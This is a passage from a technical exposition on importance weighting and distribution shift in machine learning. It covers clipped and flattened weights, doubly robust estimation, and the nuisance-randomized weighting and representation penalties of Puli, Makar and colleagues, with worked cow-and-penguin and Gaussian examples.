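For the two rules in the animal example, with δ = 0.05, k is 3.7 and the two added terms are 0.012 and 0.143. The shape rule's weighted error is 0.15, so the bound guarantees a target error of at most 31%. This guarantee is loose, but it shows that the rule beats chance on the target. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If the candidates include one that is always wrong, then with at least some fixed probability, the weighted loss of some candidate differs from its target loss by at least √((average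 of w² − 1)/(4n)). The upper bound's dependence on the mean squared weight is therefore not an artifact of a crude proof.

Many weights have no upper limit. For example, the density ratio of two normal distributions with the same variance but different means is unbounded. Cortes and colleagues show that a guarantee is still possible if the mean squared weight is finite, but in their simplest version the added term shrinks with the sample size n like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). Halving that term takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of four times as much.

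For normal distributions, the mean square of the weights is finite only if the training distribution's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues tested both sides of this threshold in a two-dimensional problem where each distribution was a mixture of two normals. At a ratio of 0.75, weighted training reduced the error fairly quickly. At 0.3, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples and varied widely between runs. A narrow training distribution produces few points in the outer regions where much of the target lies, and these points get very large weights. If the training standard deviation is 1 and the target's is 10, the weight of the most extreme point in a sample of size n grows like n^0.99, almost in proportion to the sample size.

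These results assume that the weights are known. When the weights are estimated, Feng and Tian's bound has an additional term proportional to the average absolute error in the weights.

### Flattened weights

A weight that is deliberately too even can give a better predictor than the correct one. Flattening raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 training is unweighted, and at λ = 1 it uses the full weights. In the animal example, flattening amounts to aiming at a distribution between the training data and the target:

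| Power λ | Weighted share with the usual background | Effective sample size | Weighted accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 800 | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 360 | 50% |

With half-flattened weights, the sample keeps 80% of its effective size, and training still selects the shape rule, which is right 85% of the time. If the shape rule were right only 70% of the time, training with these weights would select the background rule, which is no better than chance on the target. A larger sample would not correct that mistake.

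The power λ therefore has to be chosen for the target distribution. Ordinary cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and measures the error on the rest, is unsuitable because it estimates the error on the training distribution. Sugiyama and colleagues weight the held-out errors by the full density ratio and prove that this gives an almost unbiased estimate of the target error. In their 1,000 repeats of the straight-line experiment, choosing λ by weighted cross-validation gave an average squared error of 0.077 on the target, compared with 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation. The best λ in hindsight gave 0.069, most of which is label noise that no predictor could remove.

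Weighted cross-validation works well in this one-dimensional example, but it uses the same weights whose high variance is the problem. If a few examples have most of the total weight, the chosen λ depends heavily on how those examples are split between training and validation.

### Clipped weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a limit B with B. It reduces the variance most where the variance comes from, and the bias it adds is easy to write down:

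clipping bias = average of max(w − B, 0) under the training distribution

The clipping bias is the share of the target distribution that the clipped weights leave out. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, clipping lowers any predictor's weighted loss by at most this amount, so in large samples it can worsen the chosen predictor's target loss by at most the same amount.

*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) gives an example where clipping adds little bias and makes an infinite mean square small. The training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the weight is w(x) = 1/(2√x), which grows without limit as x approaches zero. Because the mean square of the unclipped weights is infinite, the bounds of Cortes and colleagues give no guarantee. Clipping the weights at B introduces a bias of only 1/(4B). At B = 10, the clipped weights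 leave out 2.5% of the target distribution, and their mean square is about 1.75, which gives an effective sample size of more than half the sample. Raising B to 100 cuts the bias to 0.25% and raises the mean square only to 2.9.

Wang and Goel's main result concerns conformal prediction, which outputs sets of labels. They cap the weights at B during estimation, rather than clipping them afterwards, and aim for slightly more than the required coverage to offset the clipping bias. The size of this correction can be estimated from the data, because the true weights average 1 and the bias equals the amount by which the clipped weights' average falls below 1. The number of examples required depends on B and the desired precision, but not on how heavy the tail of the true weights is. The guarantee assumes that the set of candidate weight functions contains the true one or a close approximation to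 it.

In a test on wildlife camera photographs from new locations, with a coverage target of 80%, prediction sets built without weights fell well short on average. Unclipped weights came close to 80% on average, and clipped weights gave the most consistent coverage over 30 trials. When Wang and Goel raised the clipping limit to 40 or 80, coverage fell clearly below the target. Their correction does not carry over directly to training a predictor. It offsets the clipping bias by aiming for higher coverage, which is possible because coverage is a single number. In training, the bias differs between candidate predictors and can change which one is selected.

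Ge and colleagues cite a result on training with kernel ridge regression, a flexible method that fits smooth functions. With a well-chosen penalty, the unweighted version is optimal when the density ratio is bounded. When the ratio is unbounded but the mean squared weight is finite, a version with truncated, or clipped, weights is optimal. Cortes and colleagues caution, however, that clipping does not always improve performance.

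### Doubly robust correction

Another way to reduce the variance is to predict the loss and apply the weights only to the errors in that prediction. Let m(x) be a model's estimate of the average loss at input x. The doubly robust estimate of the target loss is

(average of m over target inputs) + (average of w · (L − m) over training examples)

Suppose a training example has weight 50 and a loss of 0.6, and the loss model m predicted 0.5. The example contributes 50 × 0.6 = 30 to the ordinary weighted sum, but only 50 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 5 to the weighted sum in the doubly robust estimate. This estimate needs unlabelled target inputs. It is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the weights or the loss model is right. If both are wrong, the bias is the average of (estimated weight − true weight) × (true expected loss − m's prediction), so it is small when both errors are small.

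The correction also combines well with clipping. Clipped weights are too low for some inputs, and the loss model m estimates the loss they leave out, so the remaining bias is at most the clipping bias times the largest error in m. Clipping still reduces variance at the risk of adding bias, but the bias now depends on how good the loss model is. The model is least reliable where the correction depends on it most, because the inputs with the largest weights have the fewest training examples nearby.

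### A limit set by the minority examples

Better weights cannot make up for information that the sample doesn't contain. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, prove a limit for every possible method, weighted or not. Their training set has a majority and a minority group, and the target contains equal numbers of each. There are two classes and one feature between 0 and 1, and the only thing known about the distributions is that they change gradually along the feature. Under label shift, where the groups are the two classes, the worst-case excess error (the error beyond that of the best possible classifier) is at least

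1 / (600 · n_min^(1/3))

where n_min is the number of minority examples. The number of majority examples does not appear. Even with endless majority data, one would know exactly how common the majority class is at each value of the feature, but not whether the minority class is more common there, and the right prediction depends on both. Halving the bound takes eight times as many minority examples.

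A simple method matches this rate up to a constant. It discards majority examples at random until the groups are equal, which is called undersampling, then divides the feature's range into about n_min^(1/3) intervals and predicts the more common label in each. Undersampling would leave 200 of the 1,000 animal pictures, while weighting gives an effective sample size of 360. As the imbalance grows, the ratio of the larger number to the smaller approaches 2 but never exceeds it, so the advantage of weighting over undersampling is also a constant factor.

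Chatterji and colleagues prove a similar limit when the groups differ in their inputs but the label given the input is the same in both. The majority examples then help to the extent that the groups overlap. Let τ be 0 if the groups never share an input and 1 if their inputs have the same distribution. The excess error is at least

1 / (200 · [(2 − τ) · n_min + τ · n_maj]^(1/3))

With 100 minority and 900 majority examples, the number in square brackets is 208 at τ = 0.01, and the majority contributes only 9 of it. At τ = 0.5 it is 600, and the majority contributes 450.

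The theorems describe one-dimensional problems, but an experiment on photographs showed the same pattern. Chatterji and colleagues trained weighted neural networks to distinguish cats from dogs, starting from 2,500 cats and 500 dogs. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about six percentage points, while adding only cats brought little or no gain and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original proportion was less than two points better than adding dogs alone.

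The limits apply to label shift and to shifts in the inputs of groups that share one labelling rule. The cow and penguin problem is the second kind only if the animal in each image is unambiguous, so that the background adds no information about the label. The limits are also worst-case limits for methods that assume only gradual change, and knowing more about the shift can make the majority examples useful again. For instance, if the animal's shape determines the label on any background, a penguin on snow also provides information about penguins on grass.

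## Weights that make the label independent of a nuisance

The guarantees so far concern one target distribution. Puli and colleagues weight the training data towards the nuisance-randomized distribution and prove guarantees for a whole family of distributions. Their weights require data only from the training distribution.

### The nuisance-varying family

In symbols, every member q of the family introduced earlier has the form

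q(y, z, x) = p(y) · q(z | y) · p(x | y, z)

Only q(z | y), the frequency of each nuisance value for a given label, differs between members.

The formula can also be read causally, with the label and the nuisance together producing the input. For example, an animal and its surroundings determine the photograph. The predictor then infers one of the causes, the label, from the effect. This reading gives a reason to expect p(x | y, z) to stay fixed, because a camera records a penguin on grass in the same way whether such scenes are common or rare.

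The label and the nuisance can be correlated without either causing the other. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, study the same kind of family and assume that the two are correlated only through something else, such as where the data come from. Moving a cow onto snow, for example, doesn't change which animal it is. The same structure can describe text, as in an example from *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), where the input is a short biography, the label is the person's occupation and the nuisance is their gender. The occupation determines which job duties the text mentions, and the gender determines the names and pronouns.

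### Deriving the weight

The nuisance-randomized distribution, written p⊥ here, keeps the training frequencies of the label and of the nuisance but makes the two independent:

p⊥(y, z, x) = p(y) · p(z) · p(x | y, z)

The training distribution factors in almost the same way:

p(y, z, x) = p(y | z) · p(z) · p(x | y, z)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels p(z) and p(x | y, z), which leaves the importance weight

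w(y, z) = p(y) / p(y | z)

An example gets a low weight if its nuisance makes its label more likely than usual, and a high weight if the nuisance makes it less likely. For the table of cows and penguins, the formula gives weights of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and 0.5/0.1 = 5, as before.

The formula also works when the groups are uneven. Suppose the training set has 600 cows, 540 of them on grass, and 400 penguins, 40 of them on grass, with the rest of both on snow. Cows make up 540 of the 580 grass images, so a cow on grass gets weight 0.6/0.931 = 0.64, and a penguin on grass gets 0.4/0.069 = 5.8. After weighting, there are 348 cows and 232 penguins on grass, and 252 cows and 168 penguins on snow. The totals are still 580 on grass and 420 on snow, but cows now make up 60% of the images on each background, the same as their share of the whole set, so the background no longer helps predict the animal.

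Keeping the training frequency of each nuisance value is convenient but not necessary. Puli and colleagues prove the same guarantees for any p(z) that gives every nuisance value a positive probability.

### Estimating the weights

In practice p(y | z) is unknown, but we can estimate it with an ordinary model that predicts the label from the nuisance alone. The procedure has four steps.

1. Split the training data into several parts, say five.
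2. For each part, train a classifier on the other four to predict the label from the nuisance.
3. Use that classifier's probabilities to compute p(y)/p(y | z) for the examples in the part it has not seen.
4. Train the final predictor, which sees only the input, on the weighted data. One can multiply each example's loss by its weight or draw examples with probability proportional to their weights.

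Steps 1 to 3, called cross-fitting, ensure that no example's label influences the model that produces its weight. Without cross-fitting, a neural network can memorize its training labels if the nuisance is detailed enough to identify each example. It then assigns a probability of 1 to every training example's label, and the weight becomes p(y)/1 = p(y). If both labels are equally common, every example gets weight 0.5, so the weighting has no effect.

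Even with cross-fitting, the estimated probabilities can be inaccurate, and Puli and colleagues warn that deep networks tend to be overconfident. Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.9 for the usual label and 0.1 for the other one, but the network estimates 0.98 and 0.02. In the set of 1,000 images, the 900 usual ones get weight 0.51 and the 100 unusual ones get weight 25. The unusual images have 84% of the total weight, so the weighting reverses the correlation instead of removing it. A predictor that takes grass as a sign of penguins would be 84% accurate on these weighted data, nearly as good as the shape rule. One way to detect such an error is to train a new classifier to predict the label from the nuisance on the weighted data. If the weights are right, it can't predict the labels of held-out examples any better than the label frequencies alone would.

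Estimation errors can also change the label frequencies. Puli and colleagues correct this by multiplying each weight by the label's original frequency and dividing by its frequency in the weighted data.

One can also obtain the same distribution without weights by training a generative model of p(x | y, z), drawing a label and a nuisance independently of each other from the training data, and generating an input for each pair. This avoids very large weights, but the generated inputs must be realistic enough that a predictor trained on them works on real inputs.

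### The border of an image as a nuisance

Recording the background of every photograph takes a lot of work, whether by labelling it by hand or by separating each animal from its surroundings. Puli and colleagues instead use the border of the image as the nuisance. For bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the border is everything outside the central square of 196 by 196 pixels, which amounts to 11,760 pixels with three colour values each.

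Sorting the images into groups by label and nuisance, as in the table of cows and penguins, is impossible here because hardly any two photographs have the same border. Nearly every group would contain a single image. A group's share of the training data would not show how strongly borders of that kind are linked to the label, and a method that tries to do well on every group would have to memorize individual images.

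The weight p(y)/p(y | z) avoids this problem because it does not depend on how common a border is. It depends only on the probability of the label given the border, and a classifier can estimate that by learning from similar borders. With two labels, this probability is a single number, and two very different borders get the same weights if they make a waterbird equally likely. (Puli and colleagues suggest that one could form groups after all by sorting images on this number instead of on the border itself.)

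This ratio is also easier to estimate than the covariate-shift ratio on raw images, because noise unrelated to the label doesn't change p(y | z). But if the border predicts the label almost perfectly, a few photographs still get very large weights.

The border also has to be a reasonable stand-in for the real nuisance. If the same lake fills the border and the area around the bird, weighting on the border removes most of the link between lake and label. It does not remove the link between the label and background that appears only in the centre, such as reeds behind the bird. If a bird's wing reaches the border, the weights also weaken the link between the wing and the label, so some useful information is lost.

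### What the weighted predictor guarantees

The guarantee also requires that, under the nuisance-randomized distribution, the nuisance gives no further information about the label once the input is known. This holds if one can compute the nuisance from the input, as with an image border. It can fail if the nuisance is hidden and the input contains features that mix the nuisance with the label.

Under this condition, the best predictor on the weighted data is

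p⊥(y | x) = p⊥(y | x, z) = p(y) · p(x | y, z) / p⊥(x | z)

where p⊥(x | z) is the sum of p(y′) · p(x | y′, z) over all labels y′. The first equality is the condition itself and the second is Bayes' rule. Every term on the right is the same for all members of the family, so the changing factor q(z | y) has dropped out.

One can now compare this predictor with one that ignores the input and always gives the label frequencies p(y). The measure is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gives to the correct label. On any member q, the weighted predictor's advantage is

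average of log [p⊥(y | x) / p(y)] = average of log [p(x | y, z) / p⊥(x | z)]

For each fixed label and nuisance value, the average on the right is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The weighted predictor is therefore at least as good as predicting from the label frequencies alone on every member of the family, even when the link between nuisance and label is very strong or reversed.

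The best predictor on the training distribution has no such guarantee. The table gives the average log loss (lower is better) for the cow and penguin example, assuming that shape and background are independent within each animal.

| Predictor | 90% on usual background | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the training distribution (shape and background) | 0.22 | 0.75 | 1.27 |
| Best on the weighted data (shape only) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
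| Label frequencies | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Ignoring the background raises the loss on the training distribution by 0.20. But after the distribution shifts, the loss stays at 0.42, while the unweighted predictor's would rise to 1.27.

Puli and colleagues also prove that the weighted predictor is minimax optimal, meaning that it has the lowest worst-case loss over the family. They assume the family is diverse enough that, whenever the label and nuisance are dependent in one member, that member's best predictor does worse on some other member than predicting the label frequencies would.

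1. The weighted predictor is never worse than the label frequencies, so its worst log loss is at most theirs, which is the same on every member because p(y) is fixed.
2. By the diversity assumption, the best predictor for any member with a dependent nuisance is worse than the label frequencies somewhere, so its worst log loss is higher.
3. If label and nuisance are independent in a member, that member's best predictor is the weighted predictor itself.

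The result compares the weighted predictor only with predictors that are best for some member of the family, so "optimal" does not mean best among all possible predictors. Puli and colleagues also state the result for the excess loss, which is a predictor's loss minus the lowest loss possible on the same distribution, but these steps prove it only for the log loss itself. The lowest possible loss differs between members, so a predictor's excess loss can be largest on one member and its log loss largest on another.

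The diversity assumption is also strong. It fails if the cow and penguin family includes a member with 60% of animals on their usual background. That member's best predictor uses the background only slightly, so its log loss is at most about 0.54 on every member, which is still better than predicting from the label frequencies alone.

Makar and colleagues give a simpler argument for this case. They assume that the label affects the input only through certain features, such as the animal's shape, and that these features can be computed from the input, although nobody has to know how. If the label and the nuisance are independent, the rest of the input adds no information about the label, so the best predictor uses only these features. Their relationship with the label is the same in every member, so the predictor's loss is too. They conclude that no other predictor with a constant loss does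 better.

The same facts imply minimax optimality over all predictors. Any other predictor has at least as high a loss on the nuisance-randomized distribution, which belongs to the family, so that predictor's worst-case loss over the family is at least as high too. This argument needs no diversity assumption.

The condition Puli and colleagues use is more general because it allows the predictor to use the nuisance. For example, if the nuisance is the time of day and shapes are invisible at night, the weighted predictor uses the shape by day and the label frequencies by night. Its loss depends on how many photographs were taken at night, but is never higher than the loss from predicting the label frequencies alone.

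### What goes wrong without each assumption

The training data must record the nuisance, although the finished predictor doesn't need it. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nuisances via Negativa* that this or some other extra knowledge is necessary. For any learning algorithm that sees only inputs and labels from one distribution, there is a family of distributions that includes at least one on which the algorithm's predictor is no better than chance, while the nuisance-randomized predictor is 90% accurate on every distribution in the family.

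Suppose two features each match the label 90% of the time in training, but only the first is reliable across one family of distributions and only the second across another. Both families contain the training distribution, so the training data cannot show which feature to trust, and a predictor that works throughout one family fails somewhere in the other.

Knowledge about the stable features can sometimes replace a recorded nuisance. Puli, Joshi and colleagues corrupt the input so that these features disappear, for instance by shuffling patches of an image until the animal's shape is no longer recognizable. Whatever still predicts the label must then come from the nuisance, so the corrupted image can take the place of z in the weights. They prove that the absolute differences in probability between the resulting distribution of inputs and labels and the nuisance-randomized one add up to at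 most m · ε. Here ε is the root-mean-square error in p(y | z) from using the corrupted image, and m is an upper bound on the root-mean-square of 1/p(y | corrupted image), with both averages taken under the nuisance-randomized distribution. In the cow and penguin example, m is about 7, so an ε of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.14. The average of a loss between 0 and 1 could then be off by up to 0.07.

Every label also has to occur with every nuisance value. If all 500 cows stand on grass and all 500 penguins on snow, a perfectly accurate model of p(y | z) gives each animal's label a probability of 1. Every image then gets the same weight, 0.5, so reweighting changes nothing. A model that memorizes the labels produces the same weights. No division by zero reveals the problem, because the missing combinations have no examples to weight.

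The distribution p(x | y, z) must stay fixed as well. Suppose the training photographs of penguins on grass all come from zoos and show a fence. Weighting makes these 50 images count for half of the total penguin weight, so a model can learn that a fence on grass means "penguin". If later photographs of penguins on grass have no fence, the guarantee no longer applies. The fence is a second nuisance, and weights based on the background alone do not remove its link with the label.

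Finally, the label frequencies must be fixed or known. If they change to known frequencies q(y), the weight q(y)/p(y | z) gives a nuisance-randomized distribution with those frequencies. For example, if penguins rise from 50% to 80% of the target, the weight of a penguin on grass becomes 0.8/0.1 = 8 and the weight of a cow on grass becomes 0.2/0.9 = 0.22. If the new frequencies are unknown, the predictor's probabilities are wrong in the same way as the old spam filter's.

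The confusion-matrix method for label shift could estimate the new label frequencies from unlabelled target inputs if the classifier used only the shape, because such a classifier makes the same mistakes on every member of the family. A classifier that uses the background makes different mistakes when the mix of backgrounds changes, which breaks the method's assumption.

### Related methods

Makar and colleagues write their weight as p(y) · p(z)/p(y, z), which equals p(y)/p(y | z). They study a binary label and a binary nuisance. Puli and colleagues point out that the theory requires a discrete nuisance and the algorithm requires one with few values, so the approach does not extend to cases where the nuisance is the border of an image.

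Makar and colleagues also divide the gap between a predictor's target loss and its weighted training loss into two parts. The first is the difference between its loss on the target distribution and its loss on the nuisance-randomized distribution, which is zero for a predictor that uses only the stable features. The second is the sampling error of the weighted average, to which the earlier results on variance and effective sample size apply. They observe that weighting alone removes the dependence on the nuisance in very large samples but has high variance, so they add a penalty that pushes the model's features towards independence of the nuisance.

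*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) proposes deriving predictors from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. As Puli and colleagues describe it, the method removes the unstable link from the graph and learns the prediction that would be right in the altered graph. For the nuisance-varying family, that prediction is p⊥(y | x, z), which uses both the input and the nuisance, so it needs the nuisance value for every new case.

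Bayes' rule shows how this predictor relates to the weights. Apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1,

p⊥(y | x, z) = p(y | x, z) · p(y) / p(y | z)

The ratio used to weight training examples can therefore also correct an unweighted model's predictions after training. In the earlier example of a cow's shape on snow, the training distribution gives "penguin" a probability of 0.61 and "cow" 0.39. Multiplying these by their weights, 0.56 and 5, and rescaling gives "cow" a probability of 0.85, the same as under the nuisance-randomized distribution. The correction still needs accurate probabilities for rare combinations, because any error in the 0.39 is also multiplied by 5 before rescaling.

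If the nuisance is available for new cases, it can be included in the input, and the condition that it adds nothing beyond the input then holds automatically. Puli and colleagues show that, among the predictors their guarantee covers, p⊥(y | x, z) then performs best on every member of the family. This is useful when the nuisance is a hospital's scanner model, which staff can look up, but not when the nuisance was recorded only for the training data.

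## When weights alone are not enough: features that mix label and nuisance

Even with correct weights and unlimited data, a predictor can fail on some distributions in the family if the nuisance is not recorded for new cases and the input does not reveal it. The cause is a feature that depends on both the label and the nuisance. For example, a dark animal and a dark background both lower a photograph's average brightness, so someone who sees only the average cannot tell how much of it comes from the background.

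### A Gaussian example

Puli and colleagues construct a family in which the label and the nuisance are single numbers and the input is a pair of numbers. Writing N(m, v) for a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, its members are

y ~ N(0, 1), z ~ N(ay, 0.5), x₁ ~ N(y − z, 1.5), x₂ ~ N(y + z, 0.5)

The members differ only in the number a, which sets the link between label and nuisance. At a = 0, the label and nuisance are independent. Both inputs mix the label with the nuisance, but with opposite signs.

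Suppose that exactly correct weights have turned the training data into the member with a = 0. The best predictor there is

prediction = (6/23) · x₁ + (10/23) · x₂ = (16/23) · y + (4/23) · z + noise

It relies more on x₂, which has less noise, so the nuisance z does not cancel. At a = 0 this does little harm, because z only adds noise. On other members z varies with the label and adds (4/23) · a · y to the prediction on average. At a = −4 this term cancels the (16/23) · y term, and the prediction contains no information about the label.

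The average squared error on member a is

112/529 + [(7 − 4a)/23]² ≈ 0.21 + (0.304 − 0.174a)²

Ignoring the input and always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. The weighted predictor does worse than that when a is below about −3.4 or above 6.9. Measured by log loss, it already does worse below −2.1 or above 5.6, because it goes on claiming a variance of 0.304 however large its errors become. (Puli and colleagues put these limits at −1 and 5, but their calculation treats the noise in the two inputs as independent, although both contain the noise in z.)

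Adding the inputs removes the nuisance, since x₁ + x₂ = 2y + noise. The best predictor based on the sum is (x₁ + x₂)/3, with squared error 1/3 on every member. The table compares the squared errors, with a = 1 as the training distribution.

| Predictor | a = −4 | a = −2 | a = 0 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at a = 1 (no weights) | 3.10 | 1.36 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Best at a = 0 (correct weights) | 1.21 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
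| Sum of the inputs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Ignoring the inputs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Weighting helps a great deal, but it does not limit how large the error can get. Using the sum does, but the weighted predictor has the lower error for a between about −0.3 and 3.8. At a = 0, for example, the squared error is 0.333 with the sum and 0.304 with weighting.

Puli and colleagues attribute the failure to an input whose correlation with the label changes sign. They write that x₁ is positively correlated with the label at a = 0 and negatively at a = −2, but this swaps the two inputs. The covariance with the label is 1 − a for x₁ and 1 + a for x₂, so at a = −2 it is 3 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

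The variance of the nuisance z also affects the predictor. At a = 1, z has a variance of 1.5, and the weight p(y)/p(y | z) keeps that variance instead of reducing it to 0.5. The best predictor is then (14/47) · x₁ + (18/47) · x₂. This is closer to the plain sum, so its squared error does not exceed 1 until a falls below about −6.7. Any positive p(z) leads to the same predictor under the condition from the previous section, but when that condition fails, the choice of p(z) affects how far a can shift before the predictor becomes unreliable.

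### Uncorrelating representations

The input in the Gaussian example does not meet this condition, because the nuisance z still adds information about the label once the input is known. Anyone who knows z can add it to x₁ and subtract it from x₂, which lowers the squared error at a = 0 from 0.304 to 0.273.

Puli and colleagues therefore apply the condition to a function of the input, r(x), instead of the input. They call r(x) an uncorrelating representation if, under the nuisance-randomized distribution, the nuisance gives no further information about the label once r(x) is known. The sum x₁ + x₂ qualifies because it does not contain z. Neither x₁ nor x₂ qualifies alone. In the cow and penguin problem, the animal's shape is uncorrelating.

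The earlier guarantee still holds when r(x) replaces x. For any choice of p(z), the log loss of the predictor p⊥(y | r(x)) is never higher than that of the label frequencies.

This guarantee is only a lower limit on performance. A constant representation is also uncorrelating, and so is the presence of snow, which is independent of the label once the data are weighted. With either one, a model can do no better than predict the label frequencies. The remaining task is to find the uncorrelating representation that predicts best.

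### Why one representation can be best on every member

A representation that is best on one member might be expected to lose to another elsewhere. Puli and colleagues prove that this does not happen if some uncorrelating representation r* is "maximally blocking", which means that, once r* and the nuisance are known, no other uncorrelating representation gives any further information about the label. The proof compares r* with any other uncorrelating representation r on a member q:

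1. The advantage of r* in log loss is the average under q of log [p⊥(y | r*) / p⊥(y | r)].
2. Both representations are uncorrelating, so conditioning on z as well changes neither probability. Because r* blocks r, adding r to the conditions in the numerator changes nothing either. The ratio becomes p⊥(y | r*, r, z) / p⊥(y | r, z).
3. Bayes' rule turns this into p(r* | y, z, r) / p⊥(r* | z, r). The numerator is the same in every member of the family, so for fixed y, z and r the average of the logarithm is again a Kullback-Leibler divergence and cannot be negative.

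The theorem also gives a way to find such a representation. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable lowers the log loss in predicting another, and it is zero only if the two are independent. Among uncorrelating representations, r* has the highest mutual information with the label under the nuisance-randomized distribution, and any other that matches this value performs equally well on every member of the family. The search therefore requires only the weighted data, not data from the other distributions.

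The theorem assumes that a maximally blocking representation exists. In animal photographs, the animal cut out from its background would be one. The sum in the Gaussian example is not, because it fails to block the difference x₂ − x₁, which equals 2z plus noise and is therefore uncorrelating. Once z is known, the noise in the difference can be calculated, and it is correlated with the noise in the sum. The sum is still the best linear choice because, apart from a constant, the only linear uncorrelating representations are multiples of the sum and multiples of the difference, and the difference alone does not predict the label.

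### From the condition to a training objective

The method of Puli and colleagues, Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD), first weights the data by p(y)/p(y | z) and then trains the representation and the predictor together. The natural objective is to maximize

average of log p(y | r(x)) − λ · I(y; z | r(x))

on the weighted data. The second term is the mutual information between label and nuisance once r(x) is known, which is zero for an uncorrelating representation. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

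Training can get stuck with this objective. Suppose the representation starts out as x₂ − x₁ in the Gaussian example, which predicts nothing but has zero penalty. Adding a small term s · y raises both its information about the label and the conditional mutual information by about s²/8. If λ is above 1, this change lowers the objective, even though continuing in that direction would eventually lead to the sum. Puli and colleagues plot the objective at λ = 20 and find that the difference is a local maximum and the sum is the global one.

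Raising λ gradually during training could help, but someone would have to choose the schedule. They instead require the representation to be independent of the nuisance as well. Together with the original condition, this means that the pair (y, r(x)) is independent of z, and the penalty becomes

λ · I([y, r(x)]; z)

The difference x₂ − x₁ now has a high penalty, so training has a reason to leave it.

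A second network, the critic, is used to estimate the penalty. It is trained to distinguish real combinations of label, representation and nuisance from combinations in which the nuisance comes from a different example. Its predicted odds give the density ratio, as in the classifier method for covariate shift, and the average log ratio is the mutual information. Training alternates between the critic and the predictor. A critic that is too weak will miss some dependence, so a small measured penalty does not prove independence.

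The joint requirement can also exclude the best predictor. Puli and colleagues prove this with an example, restated here in terms of day and night. A sensor reading agrees with a binary label 90% of the time by day and 50% of the time at night, and the input consists of the reading and an indicator of whether it is day. The best predictor uses the reading only by day, and is 70% accurate if half of the cases occur by day. But this predictor depends on the time of day, so the joint penalty rules it out. In this example, only a constant representation satisfies the joint requirement exactly, and it gives 50% accuracy.

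### Which independence to demand

Two other methods add an independence penalty for the same family of distributions. Makar and colleagues require the representation to be independent of the nuisance in the weighted data. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) start from the premise that a prediction should not change if the nuisance alone were different, and derive that the representation must be independent of the nuisance among examples with the same label.

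| Penalty | What has to be independent | Needs weighted data? |
|---|---|---|
| Makar and colleagues | r(x) and z | Yes |
| Veitch and colleagues | r(x) and z, given y | No |
| Puli and colleagues, original | y and z, given r(x) | Yes |
| Puli and colleagues, joint | (y, r(x)) and z | Yes |

The set of 1,000 cow and penguin images shows why the weights are needed. Suppose a shape detector identifies 85% of the animals correctly on either background. On grass, where 90% of the animals are cows, it reports a cow in 78% of the images, and on snow in 22%. Without weights, a penalty on dependence between the detector's output and the background would therefore penalize the detector for identifying the animals correctly. With the weights, it reports a cow in 50% of the images on each background, and the penalty is zero.

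The conditional requirement avoids this problem because the detector reports a cow for 85% of the cows on either background, with or without weights. A representation that satisfies the requirement on one member of the family satisfies it on all of them. The probability of the label given the representation is then also the same on every member, so in principle weights are unnecessary.

The joint requirement of Puli and colleagues is equivalent to the conditional one once weighting has made the label and the nuisance independent. They object that the conditional requirement rules out useful predictors, such as the one that uses the time of day, but their final method rules out the same predictors, as they acknowledge in their appendix.

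The requirement of Makar and colleagues is weaker. The sensor reading in the day and night example meets it, because the reading is positive half of the time both by day and at night, even though its accuracy differs between the two. Makar and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the label affects the input only through stable features. Under that assumption, the penalty only reduces the amount of data needed.

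They measure dependence by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This is the largest difference, over a rich set of functions, between a function's average on the representations of examples with z = 0 and its average on those with z = 1. If the label is an exact function of the representation and the MMD is at most τ on the weighted distribution, the loss on any member of the family exceeds the loss on the weighted distribution by less than 2τ.

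For linear models, they also bound the sampling error. Without the penalty, the bound is proportional to √(B₁² + B₂²)/√n, where B₂ limits the size of the input in the direction along which the nuisance shifts its average, and B₁ limits its size in all other directions. A penalty strong enough to make the MMD zero removes B₂ from the bound. If B₂ is three times B₁, the bound shrinks by a factor of about 3.2, so a tenth of the data would give the same bound. This compares upper bounds, not the errors themselves. Requiring zero MMD introduces no bias, because the best stable predictor satisfies that constraint.

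### What the penalty added on chest X-rays

Makar and colleagues tested weights and penalties separately on pneumonia detection, with the patient's sex as the nuisance. They selected training data from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, so that 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. In the shifted test data, half of each sex had it. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random pneumonia image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance.

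| Training method | Shifted test data | Same distribution as training |
|---|---|---|
| No weights, no independence penalty | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Weights alone | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Conditional penalty, no weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Weights and MMD penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Adding the penalty to the weights improved the result on the shifted distribution by 0.06, about three times the standard error of the weights-only figure, with almost no loss on the original distribution. The benefit of the weights is harder to judge. Unweighted training should do best on the original distribution, but it scored far below weighted training there, and its standard errors over five runs were more than 0.06. The unweighted networks probably trained poorly for some other reason. If so, the comparison overstates how much weighting helped.

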